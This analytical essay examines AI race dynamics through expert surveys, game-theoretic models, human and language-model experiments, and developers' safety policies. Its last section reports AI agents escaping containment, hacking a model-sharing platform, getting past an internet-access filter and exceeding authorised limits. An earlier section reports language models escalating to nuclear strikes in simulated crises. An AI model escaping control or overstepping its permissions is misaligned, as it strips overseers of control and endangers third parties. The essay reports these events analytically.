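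The post counted the Uber crash partly as an accident, and a commenter objected that the engineers had decided to put looking good ahead of safety. The post's author largely agreed and later wrote that the categories mostly added confusion, because "when stuff goes wrong, it can be due to malintent, incompetence, or the incentives," and often all three are involved.

This is a better checklist for a single case. For the Uber crash, an investigator would ask about the operator watching television, the missing safety staff and the pressure to impress a new chief executive, and would find no sign of malice. However, "incentives" covers pressures both inside and outside a company, and anyone asking whether a rival would have behaved the same way still has to separate the two.

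A reader commenting on the post recommended a legal scale that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. The scale ranks people by what they knew or should have known, not by their incentives, so two equally reckless developers would rank the same even if one was desperate for money and the other was rich.

### What experts expect from competition

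Many specialists share the worry about races. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the *Delphi method*, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing others' answers and reasons. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses.

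Competitive dynamics, a category covering races among AI developers and among states, scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity over the next five years. It tied for the highest score among 24 risks with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual, and a 7 percent chance if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

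That fall suggests the experts think people can influence the race. Saeri and colleagues caution that risks with higher starting estimates have more room to fall. But dangerous capabilities started higher, at 21.5 percent, and fell by about the same ten points, so extra room is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The survey described the efforts only briefly, so experts may also have imagined different ones.

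Saeri and colleagues interpret the results as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the burden while everyone benefits. They write that without outside constraints the actors whom experts hold most responsible, chiefly governments and developers of general-purpose AI, "have structural reasons not to act on that responsibility". Saying that actors have reasons not to act is a weaker claim than predicting that they won't, and when the experts held developers responsible for the danger, they presumably thought developers could do something about it.

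The percentages are averages of the panellists' judgements, so they don't measure how often races cause harm. The panellists were AI risk specialists who rated only subjects they said they knew. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists may be more worried than other experts and less accurate than practised forecasters. When all participants chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, competition wasn't among the five most common choices.

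The survey also did not ask which developers or states would cause a catastrophe. Its 16.6 percent average would be the same whether the risk came from five developers, each with an independent chance of about 3.6 percent of causing one, or nearly all of it came from one reckless developer and almost none from the other four.

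## What does a model of an AI race predict about each competitor?

Experts can estimate the probability of a race without saying who will be reckless in it. A mathematical model has to be more specific, because it must give every competitor a goal and a choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later ones still build on.

### How much safety a team gives up

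In this model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues give all the teams the same enmity and draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because a team can add at most 1 point to its score by abandoning safety.

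They then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases lowering its safety only adds risk. The gain and the loss balance when every team chooses s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, an enmity e of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

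If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. More capable teams are more careful, because they can expect to win without taking as much risk.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety depends on the capability gap between the top two teams. The leader takes just enough risk that the runner-up would gain nothing by taking even greater risks to overtake it. The leader's safety is then the gap divided by e, up to 1.

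These formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity makes the race more dangerous, and extra teams usually do too. But extra teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five.

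In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know it has a close rival has less reason to cut corners. Knowing everybody's capability is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when enmity and µ are both low.

### Two teams in the same race

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams choose the same level of safety. This prediction depends on the assumption that the teams are alike, as well as on the structure of the race. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could give the teams different levels of enmity. Suppose that in the race with two teams and µ = 1, one team has an enmity of 1 and the other 0.6. Balancing the gains and losses for each team separately gives a safety of about 0.63 for the more hostile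 team and 0.71 for the milder one. If both had an enmity of 1, each would choose 0.5. To predict what either team will do, we therefore need to know both teams' enmity.

Enmity is an actor-level factor because it depends on what a team's leaders think of their competitors and what they expect to happen if a competitor wins.

Teams that are otherwise alike can also choose different levels of safety because their capabilities differ. In a race among five teams that each know only their own capability, with an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.6 chooses a safety of 0.2, and one with a capability of 1.8 chooses 0.6. Someone who knew only n, µ and e could calculate the overall risk but couldn't tell which team would choose which level of safety.

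Whether capability is an actor-level factor is less clear. Waltz counted relative power as part of structure, so he could accept that a strong team and a weak one will behave differently because they aren't similarly placed. But an AI team's capability comes largely from its staff, money and ideas, so an analyst would have to look inside each team to measure it.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, a competitor's choice also depends on capability and hostility. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

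### Two places for five companies

Even complete knowledge of every competitor may not be enough to predict what each one will do. Suppose five identical companies are each deciding whether to build a risky AI system. Each company that builds one earns 10 minus 4 times the number of builders, and a company that stays out earns 0. A lone builder would earn 6, two builders would earn 2 each, and three would lose 2 each.

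If only one company is building, another can gain by building too. If three are building, each would do better to stop. So exactly two companies build in every *pure-strategy* equilibrium, meaning one in which no company leaves its choice to chance. The two can be any of the ten possible pairs.

An analyst who knew these payoffs could predict with some confidence that two companies would build risky systems, but would have no reason to predict that any particular company would. If all ten possible pairs of companies are equally likely, each company has a 40 percent chance of building. The best guess for each company is therefore that it will stay out, and two of the five guesses will be wrong.

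The model could predict which companies build if the companies differed enough. A company that earned 1 more than the others from building would still lose 1 as the third builder, so it would stay out in some equilibria. A company that earned 3 more would gain even as the third builder, so it would build in every equilibrium. The order of decisions could also determine which companies build. If the companies decided in turn and could see earlier decisions, the first two would build. To identify them, the analyst would need to find out which companies had their chips and engineers ready.

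The number of builders is also uncertain. In another equilibrium, each company builds with a probability of 37.5 percent, which makes the expected profit from building zero. Exactly two companies then build about 34 percent of the time, and three or more build, and lose money, about 28 percent of the time. This equilibrium might arise if the companies decided at the same time and couldn't work out who should stay out.

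### Models with more than one equilibrium

Armstrong and colleagues' race with public information also has more than one equilibrium, although they report only one. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. Their formula gives the safest equilibrium, in which the leader chooses a safety of 0.4. But if the more capable team wins ties, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader chooses 0.3 and the runner-up 0.1. The leader would lose the race if it were any more careful. The runner-up could win only by going below 0.1, and it would rather lose to a rival with a safety of 0.3.

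In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. They consider two states and add a number, the race's *decisiveness*, that determines how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.5 higher than the other's wins about 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99 percent when it is 10.

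In their model, races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that luck plays less part in the outcome. Learning each other's capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart, but may lead them to cut safety drastically if they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive, so Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information applies mainly to those races.

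Emery-Xu and colleagues find a unique *symmetric* equilibrium in each of their information scenarios, which means that only one equilibrium has both states following the same rule. This does not rule out equilibria in which the states follow different rules. The example with five companies also has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which each company builds with a probability of 37.5 percent, but an analysis of that equilibrium alone would miss all ten pairs.

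*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which companies behave alike even though they want different things. Each company decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions give it a better chance of winning a prize, but a disaster strikes everyone if any company passes an unknown threshold. The company with the loosest restrictions therefore determines the risk for all. A more careful company would lower its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match.

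In every pure-strategy equilibrium, all the players choose the same level of recklessness, however differently they value the prize. Waltz thought structure could rarely support this kind of prediction about choices. But whether a particular level is stable depends on the player who wants the prize most, since that player has the strongest reason to go further. To predict what a cautious company will do, we would have to study its most eager rival. Even that might leave several possible levels, and maximum recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium. Polborn mentions, as a reason for optimism, that players in such games may naturally settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them.

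The models also differ on how the number of rivals affects risk. Polborn finds that two competitors are the worst case if the prize is small compared with the harm from a disaster, because in a larger field a slightly looser policy is less likely to decide who wins. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Companies in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when more companies share the same total, more of it goes to speed. Above a certain number, companies race even though they expect the arrival of the technology to do them more harm than good. The reason, Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a company suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A company whose leaders didn't want to be responsible for the harm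 might still stay out.

Other models let companies respond to each other as a race goes on. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. The more advanced technology determines the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits. While that risk is low compared with the profits from going further, each company continues regardless of what the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop if and only if the other stops.

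The outcome then depends on trust, meaning how likely each company thinks its rival is to be rational rather than the kind of company that never stops. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while if it is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race for ever. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. The companies' profits, the danger and their opinions of each other's rationality are the same in both, so an analyst who knew all of this still couldn't say whether either company would stop.

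In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), companies can speed up, slow down and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading company's technology moves ahead of that research. When the danger is small, the two companies race in equilibrium. When it is large, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, but *pacing* is, meaning that the leader pauses once it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, while a company that is behind races to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

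A company's position helps to predict its behaviour under pacing. In this model, the two companies are identical and would swap roles if they swapped places, so if the second hurries while the first waits, that isn't a sign that the second has more reckless leaders.

### Would one developer's restraint change the risk?

Games with multiple equilibria can also satisfy Zwetsloot and Dafoe's assumption that the level of risk would stay about the same if one actor behaved differently. The assumption holds exactly in the example of the five companies if all the systems are equally dangerous. If one of the two builders withdraws on principle, another company can earn 2 by building, so one of the remaining three will take its place and the public will be no safer. In Polborn's game too, one company's caution achieves nothing if its rivals don't change what they do.

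The result is different if nobody takes the careful developer's place. Suppose five developers each have a 20 percent chance of a reckless release in some period, and their decisions are independent. The probability of at least one reckless release is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, although each developer will probably abstain. If one developer becomes perfectly careful, the probability falls to 59 percent. It would stay at 67 percent if the chance of a reckless release by each of the other four rose to about 24 percent.

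The claim that one developer's restraint is useless includes a prediction about how its rivals will respond. Someone could test that prediction by checking whether the rivals took more risks after the developer held back.

In a larger field, the assumption is nearly true even without any reaction. With twenty such developers, the probability of at least one reckless release is 98.8 percent, and if one of them becomes perfectly careful it is 98.6 percent. That probability is the right measure if the first reckless release would do all the damage, for example by causing human extinction. But if each release did separate harm, the expected number of reckless releases would matter instead. It would fall from 4 to 3.8, and the careful developer would have removed its full share of the harm.

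The reduction in total risk also depends on which developer changes. One developer with a 50 percent chance of a reckless release and four with a 10 percent chance each would also produce a total risk of about 67 percent. If the reckless one became perfectly careful, the total would fall to 34 percent, but if one of the other four did, it would fall only to about 64 percent.

Real developers' decisions are not independent, partly because they have common causes. An investment boom might make all the developers hurry, or they might all rely on the same flawed safety test. If the five always released recklessly together or not at all, the probability of at least one reckless release would be only 20 percent, and it would stay there even if one developer reformed. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci) finds that premature releases are more likely when companies' technologies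 are more closely correlated. It also finds that companies may delay in order to learn from their rivals' experiments, so a company that holds back isn't necessarily more worried about safety than its rivals.

The independence assumption also leaves out how developers react to each other. In the example with five developers, if one became perfectly careful and the other four responded by raising their probability of a reckless release to 30 percent, the total risk would rise to 76 percent. If the four instead followed its example and lowered their probability to 15 percent, the total would be 48 percent. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which players were more likely to choose unsafe development after an opponent had done so.

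Several of the models suggest that one competitor's restraint can lead others to show restraint. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race where teams differ in enmity, the hostile team chooses a safety level of 0.63 against a milder rival and 0.5 against an equally hostile one. A milder rival takes fewer risks to get ahead, so the hostile team can take more precautions. When only one team becomes milder, the chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 34 percent. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should also slow down if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer pace.

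The commitment has to be convincing, and rivals must be able to see whether the company is keeping it. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company develops a capability and when it deploys it, during which its rival can't observe the capability. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build in secret before its rival responds, and the harder it is for the two to sustain pacing.

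## Do players in the same simulated race or crisis behave alike?

Mathematical models of AI races show what competitors would do if they pursued their goals consistently. Experiments can put many players in the same race to test whether those in the same position choose alike.

### One race, 338 people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them, and 338 provided usable data. Each player ran an imaginary company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so nobody knew when the race would end.

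Unsafe choices also earned slightly more in each round, but most of the money came from the prize of 100 units, worth £2, which went to the company that was ahead at the end or was shared if the two tied. A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. Losers faced no such risk, and a setback never hurt the rival.

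The table gives the average earnings of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe against Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unsafe against Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 or 90 percent, a player does best by matching the rival, so it is an equilibrium for both to choose Safe or for both to choose Unsafe. Players can also vary their choices between rounds. In a nine-round race, a single Unsafe choice beats a rival who always chooses Safe, and it carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90 percent.

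Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected each person's choice among six gambles, a measure of taste for risk, to predict how often that person chose Unsafe. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent.

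In the 10 percent version, which they added later, the figure was 64 percent. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but the groups also differed in other ways. South Africans, for example, made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. After Fernández Domingos and Han adjusted for nationality, sex, age and taste for risk, the differences between versions were no longer significant.

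The 10 percent version comes closest to having only one sensible choice, yet players chose Safe in more than a third of their decisions. Some may have misjudged the odds, and others may have disliked picking an option called "Unsafe" for £2.

### What the rival's last move explains

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions that players made from the second round on. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because researchers who look for many patterns will find some by chance.

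Their main analysis of the decisions pools all the pairs. The other, which they had planned in advance, gives each pair its own baseline, since some pairs may be less careful than others. The table shows changes in the log odds of choosing Unsafe, so a positive number means that a player was more likely to choose it. The first three rows describe players after a round in which both had chosen Safe, except for any move named in the row.

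| Predictor | Pooled analysis | Separate baseline for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | +0.64 (p = 0.001) | +0.28 (p = 0.057) |
| Player chose Unsafe in the last round | −0.17 (not significant) | −0.62 (p < 0.001) |
| Each step of the player's lead | −0.24 (p = 0.113) | −0.29 (p = 0.064) |
| Each step up in riskiness of the chosen gamble | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.05 (not significant) |

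The rival's last move is the strongest predictor of a player's choice in the pooled analysis. Someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 percent of the time after a rival had done so. With separate baselines, the figure is only 57 percent, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The strongest predictor in that analysis is the player's own last move, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again. It is plausible that people copy a reckless rival, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating these associations as causal, because every move depends on the whole history of the race.

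The pairs' separate baselines varied so much that a pair one standard deviation above the average had about five times the odds of choosing Unsafe as a pair one standard deviation below it. These pairs played by the same rules, so the rules can't explain the difference.

The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about the rival's moves. When the pooled analysis also includes each player's first move, a lead makes an Unsafe choice less likely after a round in which both players chose Safe (−0.30 per step, p = 0.048). After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimates add up to +0.17, so a player who was ahead was, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

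A player's first move also weakly predicted later ones (+0.22, p < 0.1). Players made that move before seeing their rival do anything, and everyone in the same version of the game faced identical conditions. Some still opened with Safe and others with Unsafe, so the difference must reflect either the people or chance. The test with six gambles didn't capture this difference, but one question about gambling is a narrow measure of character.

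Together, these predictors explain little about any single decision. The pooled analysis has a pseudo-R² of 0.04, where 0.2 to 0.4 counts as an excellent fit. Players chose Unsafe about 58 percent of the time, so someone who always guessed "Unsafe" would be wrong in roughly two cases out of five.

Fernández Domingos and Han also modelled how behaviour might spread through a population. Players use one of four strategies: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's previous move, or start with Unsafe and then copy. They tend to adopt strategies that earn more, which resembles what Waltz called imitation, and they occasionally switch at random.

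When the model's players respond strongly to success, one strategy takes over in each version. Always choosing Unsafe wins at 10 percent, starting with Unsafe and then copying wins at 60 percent, and starting with Safe and then copying wins at 90 percent. At 90 percent, almost nobody in the model chooses Unsafe, although real players did so more than half the time. The model fits the real players best when success has only a weak influence and random switching is more common. Under those settings the four strategies coexist, so careful and reckless players share the same race even in the model. The real players also had little chance to learn which strategies worked, because each of them ran only one race.

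### Three language models and 21 crises

A language model can play the same game repeatedly, so a researcher can change the players while keeping the rules fixed. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

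Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the score Payne gave each one. Surrender scored −95, pulling forces back to where they had started scored 0, a limited nuclear strike scored 450 and all-out nuclear war scored 1,000. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won.

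| Model | Wins against other models, no deadline | Wins against other models, deadline | Average score of moves, no deadline | Average score of moves, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 183 | 180 |

Payne argues, under the heading "Actor Characteristics Trump Structural Incentives", that these results challenge structural realism, which he takes to predict that states with similar capabilities will behave similarly whoever leads them. His main example is a crisis in which each government's allies are watching to see whether it backs down. When Claude played Gemini, they escalated quickly to threats against cities, and the game ended after 16 turns. When GPT-5.2 played Claude, they reached a nuclear attack on a homeland military base,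 and the game ended after 19. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the crisis lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

This shows that the crisis alone didn't determine how these three games went. It is a weak objection to Waltz, who expected only broad similarities, but a stronger one to Mearsheimer, who claimed to predict more.

Even so, three games are a small basis for a claim about character. Claude played the technologically stronger state against Gemini and the state with the larger army against GPT-5.2, so its position changed along with its opponent. Random accidents that turned a move into a more extreme one also occurred in 18 of the 21 games. It is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the models rather than luck without repeating each pairing several times.

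Payne also argues that superior capabilities are useless without the will to use them, because GPT-5.2 lost all of its open-ended games to the other models despite having 57 percent of the nuclear power. But it had only 39 percent of the conventional power, so a structural realist could fairly reply that it wasn't clearly the stronger side.

Elsewhere Payne treats the same defeats as support for structural realism. He writes that restrained states will suffer at the hands of rivals who seek an advantage, as Mearsheimer expects, and that GPT-5.2's record confirms this. The two readings are compatible, because a structural theory might correctly predict the outcome of restraint without being able to predict who will choose it. In this game, though, restraint led to defeat because Payne's rules gave territory to whoever escalated further, so GPT-5.2's defeats are no evidence that the same happens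 to real states.

### The deadline or the player?

Payne treats the deadline as framing and contrasts it with material capabilities. But both players face the same deadline, which makes it part of the structure, though Waltz's narrower definition of structure leaves it out. If the deadline counts as structure, Payne's results support structural explanations more than his heading suggests.

Without a deadline, the average scores of the most and least aggressive models differed by 109 points. GPT-5.2's average rose by 122 points when it had a deadline, so the situation affected its score about as much as switching to a different model would. Claude's average rose by only 11 points and Gemini's fell by 3. With a deadline, all three averages were within 20 points of each other, which resembles Wolfers's burning house, where people of different character all head for the exits. In one game, GPT-5.2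 justified a nuclear strike on the last turn by writing that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

The averages make the models look more alike than they were. GPT-5.2 sometimes held back for most of a game and then escalated several levels near the end, while Claude escalated earlier. Claude lost all three of its deadline games against GPT-5.2. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because an accident raised the lower level it had chosen.

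It is also unclear whether the deadline caused the change. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, because each scenario either always had a deadline or never did. The scenarios with deadlines also described higher stakes. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would destroy their political system and that "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have responded to these words more than to the deadline. Under either explanation, the change came from GPT-5.2's situation, since the model itself was the same.

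A larger tournament could test this directly by running each of the seven scenarios with and without a deadline for every pairing of models, including each model against itself, with each model taking both sides. There are nine ways to fill the two seats, which gives 126 different games, or 1,260 with ten repetitions of each. Payne points out that models can play thousands of games, so this is feasible.

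### Patterns that recur whoever plays

A theory of recurring outcomes would start from what the games had in common. In 95 percent of Payne's games, at least one side used nuclear weapons, and the only exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing badly. The most accommodating move any model made was to return forces to their original positions, which accounted for 6.9 percent of choices.

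Payne suggests that training may have made it harder for models to give in than to escalate, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation may be that the game's rules and instructions discouraged all the models from conceding, even if their habits were quite different. A side that conceded would normally lose territory, and the instructions for several scenarios warned that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack.

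That would be a structural explanation, but of an outcome Waltz's theory doesn't predict. He thought a world with two great powers was relatively stable, whereas most of these games ended in total victory for one side. The game also left out much of what his theory relies on. It had no third states to join the weaker side, and each crisis began afresh, so neither power could rebuild after a defeat or learn from one.

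Intelligence Rising is a role-playing exercise about an AI race. Four teams represent two governments, usually the United States and China, and two technology companies. In each turn, every team directs its AI research and takes up to two other actions of its own invention, without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator decides the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what recurred in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

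The companies generally ended up in a race, and they stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Companies usually sided with their own country's government, and espionage was widespread. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its most advanced AI. Agreements to slow down usually required a government to step in, and even then teams often deceived each other.

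These patterns appeared with different people in the roles, as one would expect if the situation produced them. The patterns concern outcomes, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't claim that a particular company will be the first to neglect safety. They also say that AI technology has no predetermined path.

The evidence from the 43 games is not very systematic. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who had written up only 17 of the games on the standard form. They also helped design the game, judged what happened in it and co-wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions. They report that things happened "often" or "generally", without giving counts. The designers also set up the game to resemble a race. In at least 25 games, most players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and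 many of them would already have heard arguments about AI races.

Players' characters also affected how they played their roles. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. They also report that nationalising a company was easier in China, that partnerships between government and business were easier in the United States, and that American elections disrupted long-term plans. These differences between the two countries are plausible, but in a role-playing game they come from what players and facilitators already believe about each country.

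### From a game to a company or a government

Fernández Domingos and Han gave every player one rival. They didn't run the race with no rival or with five, so they can't say how many of the Unsafe choices were due to competition. They recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, which may be good advice, but their experiment didn't test it.

The danger in their race also differed from the one that worries most writers on AI. A setback harmed only the reckless winner, whereas in most models of AI races a disaster harms everyone. People might be more careful if their choices could hurt a stranger, or less careful if a rival's recklessness could hurt them whatever they did.

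Studies that use language models as players are limited by the number of different models as well as the number of games. Payne's tournament has 21 games but only three models, so it can show that these models differ but not how much a wider range of leaders would. The models have also learned from a great deal of writing about strategy. When one of them reasons like a Cold War strategist, this may only show that it has absorbed that writing, not that the writing is right. Payne answers the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models by pointing out that they behaved very differently in it. This is a good answer for their differences, but the setting could still explain what they had in common, such as their refusal to concede. He also expects these models to be replaced soon by newer versions, which may behave differently.

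Companies and governments are organisations, while each player in the race was one person with two minutes to make a decision. An executive who wants to delay a product has to persuade colleagues and investors, and may fail. The race had no equivalent of this, so the finding that a taste for gambling didn't predict Unsafe choices is very weak evidence about what would happen if a company changed its chief executive.

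## What does competition explain about the choices of AI developers?

Several AI companies delayed training runs or product releases in 2026 and published some of their reasons. A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but outsiders can check it against dates and what its rivals did in the same months.

### Policies that mention rivals

Two leading companies have safety policies that take their competitors' actions into account. OpenAI revised its policy on safeguards for dangerous models in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its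 safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so an adjustment could meet these conditions and still make smaller harms more likely. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision about rivals drew criticism at the time.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed its policy ten months later. In 2023 it had written that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped this promise, a change the company called "driven by a collective action problem". The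 old policy had committed Anthropic to making its own models acceptably safe whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations alone.

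Two rivals thus adopted the same general kind of provision within a year. Waltz expected broad similarity among states in similar positions, and shared competition is a plausible explanation here.

Competition explains the timing less well. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so their presence alone can't explain why it later withdrew it. Perhaps the pressure grew because better models brought Anthropic closer to the point where keeping the promise would set it back. Or perhaps its leaders changed their minds about how others would behave. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. So the company was responding to a forecast, and the leaders of another company might have made a different one. Internal records could help to separate these explanations. Competitive pressure would be a stronger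 explanation if they showed that a particular safety requirement was about to delay a particular model.

The change may also have been smaller than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post presented as personal views and not Anthropic's, points out that the company could always revise the policy. The policy had already included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. On this reading, the promise had always depended on what rivals did, and version 3.0 made that condition more obvious.

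In its assessment *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, the research centre that Dafoe once directed, takes the view that a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it won't follow. But it also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, Anthropic will have helped bring about the situation it was preparing for.

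### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks in August to strengthen its defences, according to CNA's *Altman tells staff OpenAI is open to slowing AI development*. In September it paused again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. That month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

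OpenAI faced much the same competitors in August as in June, so rivalry alone can't explain why it stopped in August. The obvious actor-level explanation is the incidents. Competition was, if anything, a reason to carry on. OpenAI wrote in November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

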